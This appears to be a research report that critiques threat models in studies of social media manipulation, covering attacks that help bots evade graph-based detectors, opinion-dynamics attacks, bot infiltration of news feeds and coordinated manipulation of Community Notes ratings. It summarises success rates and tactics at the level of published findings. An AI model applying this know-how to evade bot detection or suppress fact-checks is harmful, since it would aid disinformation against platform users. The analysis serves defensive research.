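Node injection seems the natural model for a bot-only attacker, because the attacker adds accounts without changing the links between other accounts. It also has a reputation for being the stronger attack. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that injection can be provably more harmful than changing an existing graph, because it gives the attacker more flexibility.

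The averaging formula shows why. Suppose each account has a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the average for a target and its nine neighbours is 0.2. An attacker who changes links can connect the target to the most suspicious existing account. If that account scores 0.9, the average rises to 0.264. An attacker who injects an account can give it a score of 1, which raises the average to 0.273. If nothing limits the features to realistic values, the attacker can enter a score of 10 and push the average above 1.

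A realistic limit on a new account's score can reverse which attack does more harm. If a new account can't score higher than 0.6, injecting one raises the average to only 0.236, and linking to the existing account does more harm. A bot-only attacker faces similar limits on a new account's age and number of real followers.

The example also assumes that the attacker can freely link the new account to the target. On a network of friendships, the target would have to accept. On a network of follows, the attacker can add the link without approval, but it affects the target only if the classifier uses incoming links or ignores direction. The claim is therefore sound as a comparison between two abstract attackers, but it doesn't show that someone with bot accounts can do more harm than an attacker who can rewrite friendships. A study that cites it should specify which links and features its own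 attacker can set freely.

Chen and colleagues also found a weakness in injection attacks. Linked accounts tend to resemble each other, but injected accounts often don't resemble their new neighbours, so defences that look for such mismatches can remove much of the threat. They propose that an attack should preserve the usual similarity between neighbours, and show that injection attacks designed to do this get past those defences.

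### Would anyone notice the change?

Similarity between neighbours is one way to judge whether an attack would be noticed. Nettack uses an older one, which looks at how many links each node has. In many networks, most nodes have few links and a few have very many, a pattern that a curve called a power law describes roughly. The test fits one curve to the link counts before the attack ($D_0$), another to the counts afterwards ($D_1$), and a third to both together. It then computes

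$$\Lambda = 2\left[\ell(D_0) + \ell(D_1) - \ell(D_0 \cup D_1)\right]$$

where $\ell$ measures how well the fitted curve explains the counts. If the two sets of counts have the same pattern, separate curves explain them hardly any better than a shared one, and $\Lambda$ is close to zero. Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. (Mukherjee and colleagues list this value as a "learning-rate cutoff", but the LR in their table stands for likelihood ratio.)

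The cutoff is strict, but an attacker can satisfy it with unrealistic changes. Suppose Ana is friends with Ben, and Carla with David. The attacker deletes both friendships and links Ana to Carla and Ben to David. Everyone still has the same number of friends, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero, however many times the attacker repeats the swap. But all four people would notice at once that a friend had been replaced by a stranger.

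Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*. They find that the existing tests rely on simple rules, so attackers can easily adapt to them and keep most of the attack's effect. Tests based on whole-graph statistics can also miss an attack until its changes are severe. The paper proposes a learned measure that scores each link by how likely it is to be part of an attack.

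Besides accepting the swaps, which a bot-only attacker can't make, the old test can reject attacks that are possible. For example, anyone with fake accounts could create 500 new ones with exactly 200 follows each. In a network of 100,000, these would probably push $\Lambda$ well past 0.004, and the test would reject the attack.

A learned score for each link is an improvement, but it still uses only the graph. A platform also sees when each account was created, how fast it followed people and who reported it. Passing a noticeability test is therefore weak evidence that a platform would miss the attack. A study can report that its attack passes, but it needs a separate argument that the attacker could make the changes.

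### Old attacks under new limits

Researchers could take a well-known attack, forbid the impossible changes and see how well it still works. Mukherjee and colleagues did this with four published attacks and compared them with BoCloak, an attack they designed for the limits of a real platform. Under these limits, an attack could change only links that involve the bot, and it could not make a human follow the bot.

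In each test, the researchers took 50 bots that the detector had correctly identified and let the attack change one link for each. They restored the original graph before moving to the next bot, so the results describe 50 separate attempts rather than 50 bots working together. The table shows how often BotRGCN then labelled the bot as human on TwiBot-22. FGA and GOttack are two other published attacks.

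| Attack | Without platform limits | With platform limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 79.8% | 9.3% |
| FGA | 71.9% | 4.0% |
| PR-BCD | 75.8% | 8.7% |
| GOttack | 84.3% | 6.9% |
| Random change | not reported | 5.1% |
| BoCloak | 86.7% | 86.7% |

Under the limits, Nettack fooled the detector about five times in 50, not much more often than a random change did. BoCloak succeeded about 43 times in 50. Allowing more links helped the old attacks only a little. With five changes per bot, the success rate was 14 per cent for Nettack, 25 per cent for PR-BCD and 94 per cent for BoCloak.

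Someone who tested the detector only with Nettack would have concluded that it was safe against realistic attackers. The old attack's failure shows only that this attack works poorly within the limits. For instance, PR-BCD's settings in the comparison treated the graph as undirected, although the limits depend on direction. To claim that a classifier is robust against bot-only attackers, a study has to test it with an attack designed for what such attackers can do.

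The same mistake can make a defence look useful. When the researchers added a defence called GRAND to the detector, Nettack's success rate under the limits fell from 9.3 to 4.7 per cent, which seemed to halve the risk. But BoCloak's success rate fell only from 86.7 to 83.7 per cent.

The 86.7 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk on a real platform, because BotRGCN performs poorly on TwiBot-22 even without an attack. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bots it catches with the share of flagged accounts that are bots, is only 0.58 out of 1. A poor detector may be easier to fool, but that can't fully explain the result, since BoCloak also succeeded 99 per cent of the time with one link on an older dataset, Cresci-15, where the detector's F1 score was 0.98. On BotSim-24, a simulation with more human-like bots, the F1 score was 0.96 and the success rate was 58 per cent.

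In the comparison, BoCloak also changes parts of the bot's profile, which the link budget doesn't count. FGA, for example, ran with feature changes switched off, so some of the gap may come from the profile changes rather than a better choice of link. These changes are realistic, since the holder of a bot account can edit its profile. The attacker also knows the training graph and its labels, and can watch which accounts the platform removes. An outsider could observe some removals but would rarely have the labels.

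The researchers also tested new accounts, using random links as the baseline because they had no published attack to compare with. On TwiBot-22, a new bot with one random link passed as human 13 per cent of the time. With 20 random links, it passed 97 per cent of the time, nearly as often as BoCloak's bots did with one link. On BotSim-24, new bots with 20 random links passed only 22 per cent of the time. A study of bot-only attackers should include a random-link baseline, because if random links nearly always succeed, the detector is too weak to be much of a test of a clever attack.

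### Bots, cyborgs and crowd workers in 2023

An earlier study, *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023), divided its budget by type of account. It attacked classifiers that label news posts as real or fake. Its graph joins users to the posts they have shared. This suits a bot-only attacker better than a graph of friendships does, because an account can share a public post without anyone's consent.

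The attacker could add shares but not delete them, since a platform may keep a record of a share after the user removes it. The attacker knew the type of classifier but not its learned weights, and could see the whole graph, including its labels. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that social media data is public and that attackers can infer the labels. The claim that the data is public is harder to defend now that platforms limit and charge for access.

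The data came from Twitter posts about stories checked by two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact and Gossip Cop. On the PolitiFact graph, the attacker had 100 bots that could each add one share, 50 "cyborgs" (accounts run partly by a person and partly by software) that could each add three, and 20 paid crowd workers who could each add five. Together they could add 350 shares, equal to 0.03 per cent of the graph's links. On the larger Gossip Cop graph, the attacker had 1,000 bots, 500 cyborgs and 100 crowd workers, which together could add 3,000 shares.

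In this report's terms, crowd workers are hired accounts. Cyborgs are harder to classify, because their definition would fit a bot account run with human help, but Wang and colleagues chose them to represent "compromised users", which would make them hijacked accounts. A bot-only attacker can count only on the bots, which supply 100 of the 350 shares on one graph and 1,000 of the 3,000 on the other.

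The next table gives the share of fake posts that each classifier labelled as real after the attack. GAT and GraphSAGE are other common graph neural networks, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The random attack used accounts from all three groups.

| Graph and classifier | Random shares | Bots only | All three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, GCN | 45% | 82% | 92% |
| PolitiFact, GAT | 14% | 17% | 33% |
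| PolitiFact, GraphSAGE | 13% | 16% | 28% |
| Gossip Cop, GCN | 28% | 45% | 64% |
| Gossip Cop, GAT | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| Gossip Cop, GraphSAGE | 25% | 23% | 36% |

The choice of classifier mattered more than the type of account. Bots alone fooled the GCN on 82 per cent of the PolitiFact posts but did little better than random shares against the other two classifiers. The attack had at most 62 target posts on this graph, so a gap of three percentage points is only one or two posts. The GCN result alone would greatly overstate what bots can do to the other two.

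The success rates may also count posts that the classifier already had wrong, because Wang and colleagues divide the number of posts misclassified after the attack by the number of targets. Before the attack, GAT and GraphSAGE misclassified about 14 and 20 per cent of PolitiFact posts, real and fake together, so the bots-only results of 17 and 16 per cent may reflect almost no effect.

Widely shared posts were much harder to attack. When the attack used only crowd workers, the group with the most influence per account, it succeeded on 14 to 30 per cent of fake posts with fewer than ten shares, depending on the graph and classifier. It succeeded on only 2 to 6 per cent of posts with 100 shares or more. The averaging formula predicts a drop like this, because one more account makes up less than 1 per cent of the average for a post with that many shares.

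This near-immunity has limits. The test used 10 crowd workers on one graph and 50 on the other, so it doesn't show what several hundred accounts could do to one popular post. It also used finished graphs, so it doesn't show what happens when a platform classifies a story in its first minutes, before it has been widely shared. The attack is easiest then because the story's neighbourhood is still small, and that is also when a correct label is most useful.

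Wang and colleagues used existing users as stand-ins for the accounts that the attacker controls. Users who had shared exactly one of the news posts stood in for new bots, those with more than ten shares for cyborgs, and those with more than 20 shares, all of real news, for crowd workers. The classifier represented each user by the text of their earlier tweets, so even the "bots" had a history that a real person had written. Most of the tests also relied on accounts that had already shared the target post. An attacker can have its own bots share the post first, but that share is also an action, and the budget of one share per bot doesn't count it.

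One of the baselines comes closer to real bot accounts. It adds 15 new users, five for each group, and links them to the posts at random. On the PolitiFact graph, the GCN then labelled 48 per cent of fake posts as real, GAT 12 per cent and GraphSAGE 14 per cent. These rates were close to those for random shares by existing users. But each new user's features were the average of 20 existing accounts' features, so the new users also started with a history taken from other accounts. A bot-only version of the study would give new accounts only the text the attacker wrote for them, and would count every share from the day they opened.

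## Check the budgets in models of opinion and information spread

Models of opinion and information spread describe what users end up believing or what fills their feeds, whereas an attack on a graph classifier changes how software labels an account or a post. The attack budgets in these models are harder to check against a platform, because the attacker often changes something that no platform stores, such as a person's private opinion.

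### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person has two opinions on a topic, both numbers between 0 and 1. The innate opinion is the view a person holds before social influence, and it never changes. The expressed opinion starts out equal to the innate one and then moves towards the opinions of the person's friends. At each step, everyone takes a weighted average:

$$z_i^{(t+1)} = \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, z_j^{(t)}}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

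Here $s_i$ is person $i$'s innate opinion, $z_i^{(t)}$ is their expressed opinion after $t$ steps, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the tie between $i$ and $j$, which is 0 if they have none. The 1 in the denominator is the weight people give to their own innate opinion. After many steps, the opinions settle at

$$z = (I + L)^{-1} s$$

where $s$ lists everyone's innate opinions and $z$ their final expressed ones. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $L$ is the Laplacian matrix of the network, which has each person's total tie strength on the diagonal and $-w_{ij}$ everywhere else. The exponent $-1$ stands for the matrix inverse. In that inverse, the entry in row $i$ and column $a$ is the weight of person $a$'s innate opinion in person $i$'s final one.

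Suppose two friends both start at 0.5, with a tie of strength 1. If an attacker sets the first friend's innate opinion to 0, the first settles at 1/6, because he still listens to the second, and the second settles at 1/3. The mean of the final opinions is 0.25, the same as the mean of the innate ones. Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, prove that the two means are always equal when ties are mutual.

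Attackers in these models often want to divide people instead of winning them over, so researchers measure two kinds of discord:

$$D = \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2 \qquad\qquad P = \sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2$$

Disagreement, $D$, is the sum of the squared differences between friends' opinions, counting each tie once. Polarisation, $P$, is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the mean opinion $\bar z$.

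### A limited change to everyone's opinion

*Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2020) lets the attacker change every user's innate opinion. All users start at 0, and the squares of the changes can sum to at most $R^2$. In a network of 10,000 users with $R = 10$, the attacker could move everyone by 0.1 or move 100 people by 1. Both plans use the whole budget, but the first raises the mean opinion by 0.1 and the second by only 0.01.

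Because the limit applies to the sum of squared changes, small changes use little of the budget, which strongly affects the results. To move opinions as far as possible from the starting point, the attacker should move everyone equally, whatever the network looks like. If the limit applied to the plain sum of the changes, the best plan would be to use the whole budget on one person. So a finding that the attacker should spread its effort widely, or concentrate it, may result from how the study defined its budget.

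Gaitonde and colleagues prove that the attacker can create disagreement of at most $R^2/4$, or 25 in the example. If people hardly listen to each other, the attacker creates the most disagreement by giving neighbours opposite opinions. If they listen a lot, those differences would average out, so pushing two loosely connected groups apart works best. An attacker can usually create more disagreement when people form their opinions on one network, such as a social media site, and disagree on another, such as their workplace.

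Gaitonde and colleagues suggest fake news and targeted advertisements as ways to change opinions. On a platform, their budget would allow a campaign to reach nearly everyone and shift each person's opinion by a chosen amount. A thousand bots with 194 followers each, as in the 2019 Twitter experiment, would reach at most 0.2 per cent of a platform with 100 million users. The budget suits a study of how a network responds to mass propaganda, but an attacker with only bots has no comparable power.

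### Control of a few chosen users

Chen and Rácz instead limit the number of users whose opinions the attacker can change. The attacker picks any $k$ users and sets their innate opinions to any value, and the best value is always an extreme, 0 or 1. Chen and Rácz prove that this can raise polarisation by at most $3k$, and disagreement by at most $8k$ times the largest total tie strength of any user.

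They tested the attack on a Twitter network of 548 people who had discussed the 2013 Delhi elections. Each time, the attacker chose the user whose change would increase discord most. Changing 20 users, or 3.6 per cent of the network, raised disagreement from 0.48 to 2.12 and polarisation from 0.29 to 2.34.

The eightfold rise in polarisation was small in absolute terms because opinions started close to agreement. Dividing polarisation by 548 and taking the square root gives the typical distance from the mean opinion, which rose from about 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise in polarisation was also far below the proven limit of 60 for $k = 20$. For disagreement, the measured rise was 1.64, while a tighter limit by Gaitonde and colleagues gives about 57. These limits hold for any network, so they provide little information about a particular one.

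Chen and Rácz stress that the attacker doesn't need to be sophisticated. Moving the people closest to the mean opinion to an extreme often did nearly as much damage as the step-by-step search. They compare this to the Russian IRA's operations around the 2016 US election, which other researchers had called largely unsophisticated. But the IRA ran its own accounts and couldn't set anyone's innate opinion, which the model assumes an attacker can do.

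Their random baseline, which picks users at random and moves each to a random extreme, is closer to an attacker who can't choose whom to persuade. On a Reddit network of 556 people, it did about as well as targeting centrists. But it did poorly on the Twitter network, and it reduced both kinds of discord on an artificial network with two opposed communities. Much of the attack's strength can therefore depend on choosing the right people and the right extreme for each.

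The data also need careful interpretation. A link in the Twitter network means that two users interacted, and a link in the Reddit network means that both had posted in at least two other communities, so neither represents a follow or a friendship. An earlier project estimated the opinions from the text of people's posts. Chen and Rácz used the latest estimate as the innate opinion, although posts show expressed opinions.

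To set an innate opinion on a real platform, an attacker would have to persuade a chosen person completely and permanently. Chen and Rácz describe it as taking over the account, and cite a 2018 breach that exposed nearly 50 million Facebook accounts. That breach was a failure of Facebook's own security. Known takeovers of influential accounts have lasted minutes or hours, while the model holds the change until everyone's opinions settle.

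### The same control without knowing anyone's opinion

Chen and Rácz's strongest attack uses every user's innate opinion, which no outsider could know. In *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023) give the attacker only the network. The attacker treats everyone's opinion as 0, looks for the $k$ users who would create the most discord if their opinions changed to 1, and then sets those users' opinions to 1 in the real network.

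This works because the exact starting opinion hardly affects the choice of users when nearly everyone agrees. Tu and colleagues prove that the discord will then be at least a fixed fraction of what an attacker with full knowledge could achieve. The proof requires that $k$ grow in proportion to the network, and the fraction shrinks quickly for small attacks. If the attacker changes a share $\alpha$ of the users, with $\alpha$ below about 0.45, the guarantee for the pretend problem is roughly $2.06\,\alpha^2$ of the best result. That is 2 per cent for a tenth of the users and 0.02 per cent for a hundredth. For real opinions, the guarantee is a quarter of this or less.

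The experiments are better evidence than the proof. On real networks, the methods that used only the links created about as much disagreement as existing methods that also used every person's opinion. Hiding people's opinions is therefore a weak defence, at least on topics where most people agree at the start.

Tu and colleagues consider the network easier to get than people's opinions because platforms such as Twitter publish it. X now limits and charges for this access, but the larger problem is that an attacker who no longer knows people's opinions can still change those of any $k$ people, by feeding them fake news or hacking their accounts.

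### Bots as stubborn accounts

A bot-only attacker can't edit $s$. It can add accounts that always express the same opinion and affect only the people who follow them. Modellers call such accounts stubborn, or zealots. Suppose every bot expresses 1, and let $b_i$ be the number of bots that person $i$ follows, each with a tie of strength 1. Person $i$'s opinion then settles at

$$z_i = \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij} z_j + b_i}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij} + b_i}$$

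The bots' own follows don't appear in this formula. Even if a bot follows every user on the platform, it changes no one's opinion unless someone follows it back.

A star-shaped network shows the difference. Five people all have an innate opinion of 0, and one of them, the hub, is friends with the other four. All ties have strength 1. If an attacker sets the hub's innate opinion to 1, the hub settles at 1/3 and the outer users at 1/6, so the mean is 0.20. Now suppose the attacker leaves everyone's innate opinion at 0 and adds a bot that the hub follows. The hub's opinion is then

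$$z_{\text{hub}} = \frac{0 + 4\,z_{\text{outer}} + 1}{1 + 4 + 1}, \qquad z_{\text{outer}} = \frac{0 + z_{\text{hub}}}{2}$$

which gives 1/4 for the hub, 1/8 for each outer user and a mean of 0.15. The table adds some other cases. Its last column changes the friendships to one-way follows, so that the four outer users follow the hub but the hub follows none of them.

| What the attacker does | Mean opinion with friendships | Mean opinion with one-way follows |
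|---|---|---|
| Sets the hub's innate opinion to 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Sets one outer user's innate opinion to 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Adds a bot that the hub follows | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Adds a bot that one outer user follows | 0.126 | 0.067 |
| Adds a bot that nobody follows | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the hub's account always express 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With friendships, the final mean opinion is 0.20 whichever person's innate opinion the attacker changes, because it always equals the mean innate opinion. The choice does affect disagreement, which is 0.19 if the attacker changes an outer user and 0.11 if they change the hub, whose friends all move towards it. With one-way follows, the final mean can differ from the innate mean, and the hub becomes a far more valuable target. A result from an undirected opinion model may therefore not carry over to X.

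The last row describes a hijacked account better than the first. A hijacker posts whatever they like and ignores the replies, so the account is stubborn. In Chen and Rácz's model, friends still influence the stolen account, and its opinion ends up at 1/3. The model therefore understates what a hijacker can make an account post, but it greatly overstates how long the hijacker can keep the account.

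### Turning control of users into followers

The stubborn-account formula gives a quick way to compare the two kinds of budget. When the ties between real users are mutual, adding up the formula for all $n$ of them gives

$$\bar z = \bar s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_i\,(1 - z_i)$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean innate opinion. Each follow from a real user therefore raises the mean by at most $1/n$. Moving $k$ innate opinions from 0 to 1 raises it by $k/n$, so bots need more than $k$ real follows to do the same.

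The bots' task is harder than this suggests. A single bot could get 20 followers, but the attacker can't choose which 20 people follow it, and the formula assumes that they give the bot as much weight as their own innate opinion. If the hub in the star gives the bot a tenth of that weight, the mean is 0.019 instead of 0.15.

The assumption is even more important in a large network. Suppose everyone follows the same bot with a tie of strength 1. Everyone then settles at 0.5, halfway to the bot's view, whether they have five friends or 500, because their friends move just as far and no longer counteract the bot's influence. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* reports that field experiments have found "modest, if any" attitude shifts, so a tie this strong is implausible for a stranger's account. A study should justify the weight it gives to bots, or at least show how the result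 changes at a tenth or a hundredth of that weight.

Leaving out innate opinions makes bots even stronger. In the older DeGroot model, people only average their own current opinion with those of their neighbours. A single bot with a fixed opinion will eventually bring everyone to that opinion, if each person follows it directly or through a chain of others. In this model, the bot that moved the star's mean to 0.15 would move it to 1. When a paper reports that a handful of stubborn accounts took over a network, a reader should check whether its model gave users innate opinions.

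### A simulation of bots in the news feed

An attacker may also want to fill people's feeds with poor content, whether or not those people believe it. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) simulates this on a network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts with about 180 follows each. The accounts came from 2017 data on people who often shared news and had linked to at least one low-quality source, so they were an active and fairly vulnerable community.

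Each simulated user has a feed of 15 messages. On each turn, a user is equally likely to post something new or reshare a message from their feed. They are more likely to reshare a message that is appealing, recent and already shared by several of the accounts they follow. Every message has a quality score, which users can't see. Bots post only messages of zero quality. Truong and colleagues ran the simulation until the average quality of the messages in users' feeds settled, then compared that average with the one from a run without bots.

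They added one bot for every 20 real users, about 500 in all, and varied three tactics. Infiltration is the probability that a given user follows a given bot. Flooding is the number of times a bot shares the same message, which makes the message look popular. Deception is the probability that a bot's message has the highest possible appeal.

| Infiltration | Shares per bot message | Bot messages with maximum appeal | Quality compared with no bots |
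|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | no boost | less than 50% |
| 1% | 64 | no boost | less than 70% |
| 1% | 1 | all | about 70% |
| 1% | 64 | all | less than 70% |
| 10% | 64 | no boost | about 40% |
| 10% | 1 | all | about 40% |
| 10% | 64 | all | about 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration, in which bots get real users to follow them, is the most harmful tactic. It is also the tactic the attacker controls least, because real users decide whether to follow. Bots can write appealing posts and repeat them on their own, but these two tactics have no effect if no real users follow the bots, because nobody sees the posts.

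The ranking depends partly on the ranges tested. Infiltration varied by a factor of 1,000, from 0.01 to 10 per cent, and the top value would be very hard to reach. At 10 per cent, each bot has about 1,000 followers, and each user follows about 50 bots. Each bot in the 2019 experiment reached 194 different people. Even if all 194 had belonged to one community of this size, infiltration would have been about 2 per cent. The top value for flooding would also be hard to reach, because 64 copies of a message would exceed the 50 original posts that X now allows an unverified account each day.

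In the simulation, users also never unfollow bots and the platform never removes them, so the attacker keeps whatever it gains. But the model leaves out recommendations of posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, and these could show a bot's posts to people who never chose to see them.

The simulation describes the quality of what people might see in their feeds, not whether their beliefs change, so its result belongs in the earlier steps of an estimate of persuasion. Truong and colleagues point out that the model reproduces a known pattern on Twitter, where false claims can spread further than true ones. That supports the sharing rule but doesn't test whether bots would lower quality by the amounts in the table.

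### Does it help to target influential users?

Truong and colleagues also let bots target certain kinds of followers, such as users with large audiences, strong partisans or people who often shared misinformation, while keeping each bot's average number of real followers the same. Targeting influential users reduced overall quality less than choosing followers at random. Low-quality messages crowded into the feeds of a few prominent people, where they competed with each other, and most other users saw fewer of them.

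This result is a reason not to assume that the best-connected users are always the best targets. But Truong and colleagues ran this test at 10 per cent infiltration because the choice of target made no significant difference at lower levels. The test also assumed that the attacker wanted to harm the whole community. An attacker who wants to mislead journalists or one party's voters would still target those groups, and the average across the whole community could hide the damage.

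*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), an earlier preprint from the same project, found that targeting influential users was slightly more harmful than random targeting when infiltration was low. The difference was larger when users mostly reshared messages and nearly vanished when they mostly posted new ones. The preprint's result is more relevant to a bot-only attacker with few followers, and it suggests that targeting influential users makes little difference for such an attacker.

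### What happened to the 1 per cent threshold

The preprint is better known for finding that quality falls abruptly once infiltration reaches about 1 per cent. Lou and colleagues describe this level as inducing "as little as 1% of the humans in the network to follow them". Readers could easily take that wording to mean that 99 per cent of people follow no bots.

In the model, 1 per cent is the probability that a given person follows a given bot. The main simulations had 10,000 people and 1,000 bots, so at the threshold each person followed about ten bots on average, and practically everyone followed at least one. Each person followed only about three humans. It isn't surprising that quality collapsed when more than three quarters of the accounts a typical user followed were bots.

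The threshold is gone from the revision that Truong, Lou and colleagues (2023) posted in December 2023 under the later title, and the published version has none either. Both versions use the Twitter data instead of the artificial network. In that network, 1 per cent infiltration means that each user follows about five bots and 180 real people, so bots make up less than 3 per cent of the accounts they follow. To match the old proportion, each user would have to follow about 600 bots, which is more than the simulation contains.

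The much denser network probably explains most of the change, but the later versions also halved the ratio of bots to people and gave popular messages extra weight. The 1 per cent figure does not establish a tipping point for real platforms. The published article still says that bots can do great harm by getting "only a small fraction of the community" to follow them. That claim needs the same caution, because at 10 per cent infiltration a tenth of the community follows each bot, but nearly every user follows dozens of bots.

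A clearer budget would state how many bots and how many real accounts an average user follows. It would also give the share of users who follow no bots, because real exposure is far more uneven than in this model. In the old Twitter graph, about 90 per cent of real users had no link to a fake account. In the simulation, at 1 per cent infiltration with 500 bots, fewer than 1 per cent of users follow no bots.

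### Simulated users that run on language models

The users in all these models follow simple rules. Truong and colleagues mention language models as a way to make simulated users more realistic. In such a simulation, each user is a language model given a description of a person. From the feed it is shown, the model generates what the user posts, whom the user follows or whether the user's opinion changes. The attacker's accounts can also be language models, with instructions to push a certain view.

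A simulation that uses language models can have realistic conversations and still give the attacker an unrealistic budget. Because the models are costly to run, a study may use only 100 users, so five manipulators make up 5 per cent of the population. If everyone reads the same discussion, the other 95 users all see all five manipulators, and infiltration is complete. That might be a fair model of a small group chat. On a platform with 100 million users, it would mean that the attacker had five million accounts and reached everybody. The study should state both the share of manipulators and how many of them each user sees, and should let the other agents ignore, unfollow or report them.

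The results also need checking against real data on the outcome the study is meant to predict. A model can write posts that look human without changing its stated opinions as often as a person would. A better test is to recreate a case with a known result. In the 2016 US election, for example, surveys found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes. If simulated voters' attitudes shift sharply after the same few posts a day, the voters are probably too easy to persuade. Researchers could likewise check whether a simulation of infiltration reproduces the follower counts from the 2019 Twitter experiment.

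## Check systems that count votes, ratings and reports

In opinion models, a bot that follows a thousand strangers changes nobody's opinion unless someone follows it back. But a platform can count the bot's votes, likes, reports and ratings of posts or fact-checks without any real user's consent. Systems that count these actions can therefore give an attacker with only bots more power than a follower network does. How much more depends on which accounts the system admits, how it combines their ratings and how many ratings decide each result.

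The best-documented example is Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking programme. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly under a post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google run similar programmes.

X publishes the programme's code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (*Gaming Consensus*, 2026) point out that this gives an attacker an unusually complete view of the system. Studies of most platforms need to justify assuming a white-box attacker, but this assumption is the sensible default for the core of X's scoring system.

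### Who can rate a note

X requires contributors to have been active for at least six months and to have a verified phone number and a clean record of following the rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). The number must come from a trusted carrier. X admits new contributors every week through a randomised process, its representative said in testimony on openparliament.ca. Meta requires contributors to be over 18 and to have an account in good standing that is at least six months old, with either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

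The six-month rule greatly reduces the number of accounts an attacker can use. In the earlier example with 1,000 standing accounts and 5 per cent daily removal, an average of about 0.1 accounts would be at least 180 days old. In the version where the platform caught most accounts on their first day and removed the rest more slowly, about 13 of 500 would be old enough. Buying aged accounts would raise these numbers, and random admission would lower them. A threat model for a rating system should therefore state how many eligible accounts the attacker has, which may be far fewer than the number standing.

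### How X scores a note

X's algorithm records a rating as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates. The user's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's is $f_n$, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. A note normally needs an $i_n$ above 0.40 to appear in public.

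The method, called matrix factorisation, starts from a huge, mostly empty table of users and notes and looks for the values that best reproduce the known ratings, with a penalty for large values. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without being given any user's politics, and the result usually corresponds to political orientation.

For example, suppose that $\mu$ and every $i_u$ are 0.17, close to the averages on X, and that users belong to two camps with viewpoints of −0.4 and 0.4. If we ignore the penalty, $i_n$ is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.34.

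| Helpful ratings from camp A | Helpful ratings from camp B | Helpful overall | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.46 |
| 20 of 20 | 0 of 2 | 91% | 0.16 |

X would show the first note but not the second, although a simple count of votes would favour the second. An attacker therefore gains little by adding votes that all seem to come from one camp. To get a note shown, they must make it look as if people who usually disagree have agreed on it.

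### What happens when a fifth of raters are dishonest

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (November 2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues tested how many dishonest raters it takes to keep helpful notes from appearing. (Truong also led the news-feed simulation described earlier.) They ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings so that they would know how helpful each note truly was. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed much as they are on X.

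The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In the baseline, it failed to publish 30 to 40 per cent of the helpful notes, and a similar share of the notes it did publish were unhelpful. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones. Missing ratings probably explain much of the difference, although the smaller test also used a narrower range of helpfulness. When honest raters varied widely in generosity, the algorithm missed more than 80 per cent of the helpful notes. An attack should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the errors that already occur with honest raters.

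Truong and colleagues then added two kinds of bad rater. Indiscriminate bad raters mark down any note that is helpful enough to publish, without coordinating with each other. When they made up about 12 per cent of raters and always behaved this way, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Coordinated bad raters mark down only one side's helpful notes. When they made up about 20 per cent of raters, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20 per cent to around 1 per cent, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected.

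Coordinated raters probably needed larger numbers because each marked down only about half as many notes. The number also depended on how the honest raters behaved. When honest raters were polarised, or preferred notes from one side, coordinated raters could suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes if they made up between 5 and 19 per cent of all raters.

X's algorithm filters out anyone whose ratings match the notes' outcomes less than two thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter worked well against small groups of indiscriminate raters but failed once they reached about 12 per cent, because they were then influencing the outcomes their ratings were checked against. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that, in the main model, all raters who pass the filter have equal influence on a note's quality score once the algorithm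 has accounted for their viewpoints. An older copy of the programme's documentation, Community Notes' *contributor scores*, instead describes the filter as giving more weight to good raters.

The simulation gives the attacker one unrealistic advantage. Its bad raters use each note's true helpfulness and viewpoint to choose which notes to mark down, but real raters would have to guess both.

### Fewer than ten ratings on one note

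Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, which tries to get a weak note published. Four of them work on Community Notes at xAI and another is a former intern there, so the team knows the system well but also has an interest in how it looks. The study, published in July 2026, used X's public data from January 2025, with 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. All the attacks were simulated.

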